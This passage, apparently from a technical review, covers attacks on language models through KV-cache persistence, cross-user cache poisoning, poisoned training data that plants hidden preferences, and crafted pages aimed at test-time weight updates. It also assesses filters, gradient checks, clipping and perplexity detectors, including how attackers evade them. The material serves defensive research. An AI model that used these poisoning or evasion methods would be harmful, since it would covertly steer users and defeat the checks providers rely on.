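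*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with images. A user shows the model a slightly altered photo, talks about other things, and eventually asks which stock to buy. The attack succeeds if the model then gives the attacker's recommendation (GameStop, in the running example) and hasn't mentioned it earlier. The researchers hid the photo from the model before the user asked the question, so only the cached entries of later tokens could carry its influence.

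An existing attack, optimised with the photo always visible, never worked after the photo was removed. Dobre and colleagues therefore optimised the pixels to work after the photo's removal, backpropagating through the cached entries. On Qwen3-VL-8B, their attack succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time for a stock or a political party and mostly 40% to 60% for a car or a phone.

It could also last through long conversations. After 100 turns and up to 40,000 tokens, one version still worked on 85% of images when the researchers kept the best of three attempts per image. The average over all attempts was 42%.

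The attack worked even when the model summarised the conversation and discarded everything but the summary and the system prompt, as long as the service kept the summary's cache. Success averaged 89% if the photo stayed visible until the summary and 70% if it disappeared after the first turn. These figures again use the best of three attempts. With stricter requirements for coherent replies and summaries, they fall to 64% and 57%.

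To confirm that the influence was in the cache, Dobre and colleagues took conversations where the attack had worked and recomputed the cache from the same words and the original photo. The attack never succeeded with the recomputed cache.

These attacks need inputs that an optimiser can adjust continuously. Adjusting the embeddings of a passage also produced persistent effects in a text-only model, but the experiments did not include ordinary text.

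In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text to attack a different kind of caching. Some services save the cache of a common passage, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, and reuse it for other users even when different text comes before the passage. An attacker can submit the passage with a crafted prefix, which influences the cached entries for the passage. The service may then reuse those entries for another user who submits the same passage.

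The attack worked on the first try 94% of the time on average. It still worked when the service recomputed half of the reused entries, and after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. The victim's input contained nothing written by the attacker. Ordinary prefix caching is not vulnerable to this attack because it reuses entries only when all the preceding text is identical.

Between them, the two cache attacks persist after their source text is gone, reach other users and evade checks on the visible text without changing any weights. So persistence, the advantage that weight updates had over prompts in the earlier experiments, is not unique to weights. A service that retains any internal state computed from untrusted text may have the same problem.

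### How resets, decay and later text affect a crafted change

In-Place TTT resets its fast weights between documents, and TTT-NTP restores the original matrix after each answer. As with other test-time training, these resets protect later requests but not the one that contains the crafted page.

Restoring the weights may also leave traces of the crafted text in the cache. Once In-Place TTT has changed a matrix, the model uses the changed matrix to compute later cache entries. If a service restored the matrix in the middle of a conversation but kept the cache, those entries could still carry the text's influence. A complete reset has to discard them too, and any summary the model wrote while the matrix was changed would also need to be checked.

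Developers also have a reason to reset the weights less often. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that trained on its own video stream improved much more without resets. An assistant that works for the same person every day might benefit similarly, but a planted change would then have far longer to take effect.

Decay weakens a change gradually. If the memory loses 0.1% of its content with every token, 37% of a crafted change remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. Many recurrent designs now combine decay with the delta rule. According to *KDA+* (2026), Gated DeltaNet did this first, and Kimi Delta Attention then gave different parts of the memory their own decay rates. However, decay doesn't guarantee that old content shrinks. *KDA+* found that the update in a related design, GDN-2, could amplify the state, and it proposes a modification to prevent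 this.

The effect of later text depends on the update rule. In the example with two-number keys, the memory returned (0.4, 0.68) for coffee machines after one reading of Brellin's page. The model might next read a page that recommends vinegar for coffee machines, with the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1). The delta rule would then change the result to (0.2, 0.84), removing half of Brellin's gain.

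Under the additive rule, the result would be (0.4, 1) after Brellin's page and (0.4, 1.5) after the vinegar page. The later page outweighs Brellin's contribution but doesn't remove it. Under either rule, a later page whose keys are at right angles to the coffee-machine query and to Brellin's key would leave the result for coffee machines unchanged, so unrelated text is a weak defence in a memory without decay.

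Controlling what enters the memory might help more. *Select-TTT*, a variant of In-Place TTT that selects what to store based on the question, should reduce the influence of pages on other subjects. But Brellin's page is about descaling, so a question about descaling could increase its influence instead.

Measurements of how quickly ordinary text fades may underestimate how long crafted text would last. TTT-E2E lost the pass-key, but nobody had designed the pass-key to be remembered. In the cache experiments, success rose from zero to as much as 90% once the researchers optimised the photo for the period after its removal. Optimising it over conversations of up to twelve turns instead of six raised success after 100 turns from 50% to 85%. An attacker searching for text could similarly simulate decay and later updates in a fast-weight model. But the search would have to work with whole tokens,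 and nobody appears to have tried it.

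## Checks on the text, the gradient and the updated model

Resetting the weights protects only later requests. To protect the current one, a service has to deal with a crafted text before it answers. It can check the text before training, the gradient during training, and the updated model afterwards. If a check flags a text that is also in the prompt, the service can skip the update and answer with the original weights, so the user loses only the benefit of the training if the alarm was false.

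### Content filters

A content filter is usually a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested one, Qwen3Guard, on the escalating conversations they had used to attack a simulated chat service. It judged each of the first eleven messages separately and flagged at least one message in each of the 100 conversations. The first flag came on average between the sixth and seventh message, so the service would have trained on about five messages by then but would never have reached the final request. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the filter would stop ordinary conversations.

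A filter is well suited to catching this attack because the harmful content it detects is also what makes the updates effective. But data that looks harmless can get past a filter and still produce effective updates. The reworded requests in *Safety Offset Learning* weakened refusals, and the filter tested on them flagged none.

Draganov and colleagues gave their filter much more help by telling GPT-5.1-mini how their attack worked and which person, country or religion it promoted. The filter still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A version without this information flagged 7.8% of the answers in a clean data set. The informed filter caught every poisoned example in two data sets from other attacks, so weakness alone doesn't explain its low rate here. One poisoned answer correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°", and a filter has nothing to detect in an answer like that.

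Brellin's maker can get past content filters even more easily, because praise for a descaling powder isn't harmful. A filter for harmful content would pass a page that recommended Brellin openly.

### Fluency filters

A fluency filter rejects text on which a language model has a high loss. It would probably stop the gibberish that Bouaziz and colleagues produced by gradient matching. It would likely miss most of the texts that Thrush and colleagues used to draw the number 67 in GPT-2's weights, because they read like ordinary paraphrases. The synthetic film reviews by Nguyen and colleagues had a lower average loss than real reviews, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject typical real ones.

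Test-time training makes it harder to choose a threshold for a fluency filter. Hu and colleagues' method skips low-loss text, while a fluency filter discards high-loss text. A service that used both would train only on text with a loss in between. It might reject a genuine parts list and still accept a crafted page written in clear prose.

### Rewriting the text before training

A service could also have another model paraphrase each passage, then train its own model on the paraphrase. This should defend well against text optimised token by token, because changing the words changes the gradient. It should work less well if the effect comes from the meaning or tone, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

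Draganov and colleagues tested paraphrasing on their poisoned answers by having GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the rewritten answers and asked each model to name its favourite leader, country or religion. The models named the promoted target 36% of the time, averaged over both models and four targets, compared with 58% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. GPT-4.1 mini's mentions of Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, but its mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

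In one answer in the pro-British data, the paraphraser changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags". This removed a British expression by chance, but a model cannot reliably identify which word choices are responsible for the influence.

These figures come from fine-tuning on about 50,000 answers. Nobody seems to have tested paraphrasing against a readable page optimised for a single test-time update. An attacker who knew the page would be paraphrased could also include paraphrasing in the search, as Geiping and colleagues did with random crops and shifts of their photos. That would be harder with text, because paraphrases can vary much more than crops.

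Rewriting can also damage useful text. Prices, part numbers, quotations and program code have to stay exact, and these are often the details the model predicts worst and has most to learn from. A service could limit the damage by keeping the original page in the prompt and training only on the paraphrase, but that wouldn't help models that store a long text mainly in their weights. Generating a paraphrase of a 128,000-token input would also take far longer than processing the original, which would undo the speed the method is designed for.

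### Comparing the gradient with unsafe answers

A gradient check shows how training on a text would change the model, whereas a filter examines the text's content. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers.

The researchers first tested this on insecure code. Fine-tuning a model on such code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They took two models that others had already fine-tuned this way, asked them questions unrelated to programming, and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

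The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

A screen with an AUC of 0.865 can still miss most insecure examples when it is set to raise few false alarms. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of the secure examples would catch about 31% of the insecure ones. At an AUC of 0.604, it would catch about 5%.

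The signal also appeared only after fine-tuning, too late for a check before training. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients on the original models, before fine-tuning on insecure code, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. A service deciding whether to train on a text has only the original weights, so the experiment shows that gradients can link harmless-looking data to its harmful effects, but not that a service could have found this data in advance.

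Their second experiment is more encouraging because the model that computed the gradients had not learned any bad behaviour. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, against 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the 20% with the most similar gradients and trained small models on the rest. For comparison, they removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe by content. The table shows how often GCG, the prompt attack that searches for effective tokens, then succeeded:

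| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Filtered by content | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Filtered by gradient | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

The gradient filter found something that the content filter missed, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. The success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, so the advertised reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. Removing more data wasn't better. When the researchers removed 40% of the collection for Llama, the success rate rose back to 39.0%.

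Making a large collection somewhat safer is much easier than deciding whether one page is an attack. The gradient filter removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 intended to teach safe behaviour. The removed examples included plain refusals of harmful requests. The filter's score evidently depends partly on a text's subject, so a check based on it might flag a news report about a crime.

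### Running the gradient check within one request

Reddy and colleagues processed the whole collection in about an hour on eight H100 processors, or roughly 0.03 seconds of processor time per example. They reduced the computation by using a small model with 0.6 billion weights and computing gradients only for its last four blocks. They also compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

A test-time training service has less extra work because it already computes the gradient of the text. It could calculate an average gradient for unsafe answers once, at the original weights, and compare each new gradient with it before taking the first step. This should be fast enough for a single request. The stored average gradually becomes out of date as later steps change the weights. The service would also need a separate gradient for each passage, since a crafted page's gradient could otherwise be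 hard to detect in the batch total.

Text crafted to produce a particular gradient should be unusually easy to detect by comparing gradients, if the service knows what to look for. The closer the text's gradient is to that of a particular unsafe answer, the more clearly the text stands out, because natural text rarely matches any one answer closely.

The gradient check would miss Brellin's page because the reference answers concern violence and crime, not limescale. No service could store a gradient for every product someone might promote. Comparing the page with the user's question wouldn't help either. Hu and colleagues found that training on a question almost always pushed the model towards the correct answer, so useful text is aligned with the question too.

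### Limiting the size of the update

A service can limit the effect of every text without deciding which ones are suspicious. Gradient clipping, a standard training technique, shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit C and keeps its direction:

g_clip = g × min(1, C/|g|)

A plain gradient step with g_clip changes the adversarial loss by roughly −η⟨∇L_adv, g_clip⟩. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and g_clip is never longer than C. One step therefore lowers the adversarial loss by at most about

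ηC|∇L_adv|

whatever the text says. This is approximate because the adversarial gradient changes during the step. If it changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is no more than ½Mη²C².

If the loss on the attacker's answer falls by b, the answer's probability is multiplied by e^b. With b limited to 0.1, one step could raise the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

In the earlier model with two weights, one unclipped step with η = 1 raised the probability of "yes" from 0.119 to 0.177. With clipping at C = 0.25, the adversarial loss can fall by at most about 0.25 × 0.881 = 0.220, which would raise the probability to 0.149. The actual text's gradient has a cosine of only 0.6 with the adversarial gradient, so the clipped step raises the probability to 0.136.

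The limit applies to each step, so the total effect of a long input can be many times larger. If each step can lower the loss by 0.01, 128 steps can lower it by about 1.28, provided the adversarial gradient keeps roughly the same length. This would multiply the answer's probability by about 3.6. A service that processes long inputs should therefore also limit the total distance between the updated weights and the original ones.

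Clipping limits useful learning in the same way. If L_good is the loss on a correct answer that the model could learn from the page, one step can lower it by at most about ηC|∇L_good|. The clipping threshold is the same whether the text teaches the correct answer or the attacker's. Clipping mostly affects text that produces large gradients, which is often the text the model could learn the most from. Differentially private training, which includes clipping, stopped the photo attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

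With Adam, clipping the gradient barely limits the first step, because the size of that step hardly depends on the gradient's length. A service that uses Adam has to limit the weight change directly. If the updated weights stay within a distance R of the original ones, the adversarial loss can fall by at most about R|∇L_adv|, whichever optimiser produced the change.

### Testing the model after the update

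Antonelli and colleagues proposed a check that ignores the training text and examines only the updated model. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Before and after each update, it measures the model's perplexity on these answers, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the answers more likely. If D_i is the drop in perplexity for answer i, the detector computes

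d = (mean of the D_i) / (standard deviation of the D_i)

and flags the update if d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using five LoRA steps on supplied examples. They used half of the requests to set the thresholds and the other half for the test, which had 49 attacks and 50 ordinary requests for each model. The detector caught every attack and raised at most one false alarm per model, or 2% of ordinary requests. With only 49 attacks per model, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

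All the attacks in this test used openly harmful training examples, which resemble the provider's private set, so the detector was checking for almost exactly what the attacks trained the model to do. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the detector could probably defeat it, and they leave stronger versions to future work.

Their ordinary requests were everyday instructions and maths problems, the kinds of harmless data that had weakened refusals in longer fine-tuning. In this test, five steps on such data almost never lowered perplexity consistently enough to trigger the detector. This doesn't prove that refusals stayed intact, but it makes accidental damage from a page of solved homework seem less likely.

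Feng and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen3-8B with their escalating conversations. At the published threshold of 0.77, it flagged none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which had succeeded. After they recalibrated it using half of their attacks and half of 400 ordinary conversations, it still flagged none of the remaining 50 attacks. A version that checked each update separately flagged 80% of the attacks at the published threshold, but also 81% of the ordinary conversations.

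The formula for d, the mean drop in perplexity divided by its standard deviation, explains much of this failure. If an update lowers the perplexity of one answer out of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, the standard deviation is ten times the mean, so d is 0.1 however large the drop is. For d to exceed 0.77, the update would have to lower the perplexity of about 38 answers by the same amount. The supplied examples had weakened refusals in general, while the conversations mainly affected the request they led up to.

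A provider could test for a narrow change by answering the user's question with both the original and the updated weights. If the original model refuses and the updated one complies, the service would return the refusal. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, this would probably have reduced the success rate for one answer from 73% to around 60%, the rate for the original weights with the same conversation in the prompt. The test would require generating two answers to every question. It wouldn't expose the Brellin recommendation, because useful training is supposed to change answers, so a new recommendation isn't proof of tampering.

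Asking the updated model about its preferences might reveal a preference for Brellin. Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models that had learned to express admiration for Reagan, and used another model to flag answers that seemed wrong. It flagged every evaluation of these models, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questioning worked much less well on models whose hidden preference appeared only after a trigger phrase. General questions might also miss a preference that appears only in answers about limescale.

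*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes monitoring how quickly the hidden state fades in Mamba and related models, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. The "attacks" in one main test are sentences with their words shuffled, and a simple version of the monitor flags about 70% of harmless prompts. Bonetto also reports that a model with 130 million weights scores 61% on school maths problems, which is implausible. The method is in any case designed to detect erased memory rather than a planted answer.

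### Choosing a check for each kind of text

The checks work best when a provider knows either what the crafted text looks like or what behaviour it should cause:

| Crafted text | Most promising check | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | Content filter, then the perplexity detector | The detector has not faced an attacker who knows about it |
| Messages that escalate towards a harmful request | Content filter | Unknown rate of false alarms |
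| Gibberish with a chosen gradient | Fluency filter or rewriting | No test on a test-time update |
| Harmless examples that weaken refusals | Gradient comparison, then the perplexity detector | Gradient filtering tested only on large collections; detector not tested on such examples |
| A readable page that promotes one answer | Rewriting and a limit on the weight change | No direct test, and both reduce useful learning |

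The perplexity detector is worth testing on harmless examples because it doesn't depend on their wording. If training on a page of lists made a model more willing to comply in general, its perplexity on many of the private answers should fall, as it did after training on openly harmful examples.

For Brellin's page, a provider has no list of forbidden answers to compare against. The provider can make the page less effective by paraphrasing it and keeping the update small, but it would have to do the same for an honest manual for the coffee machine.
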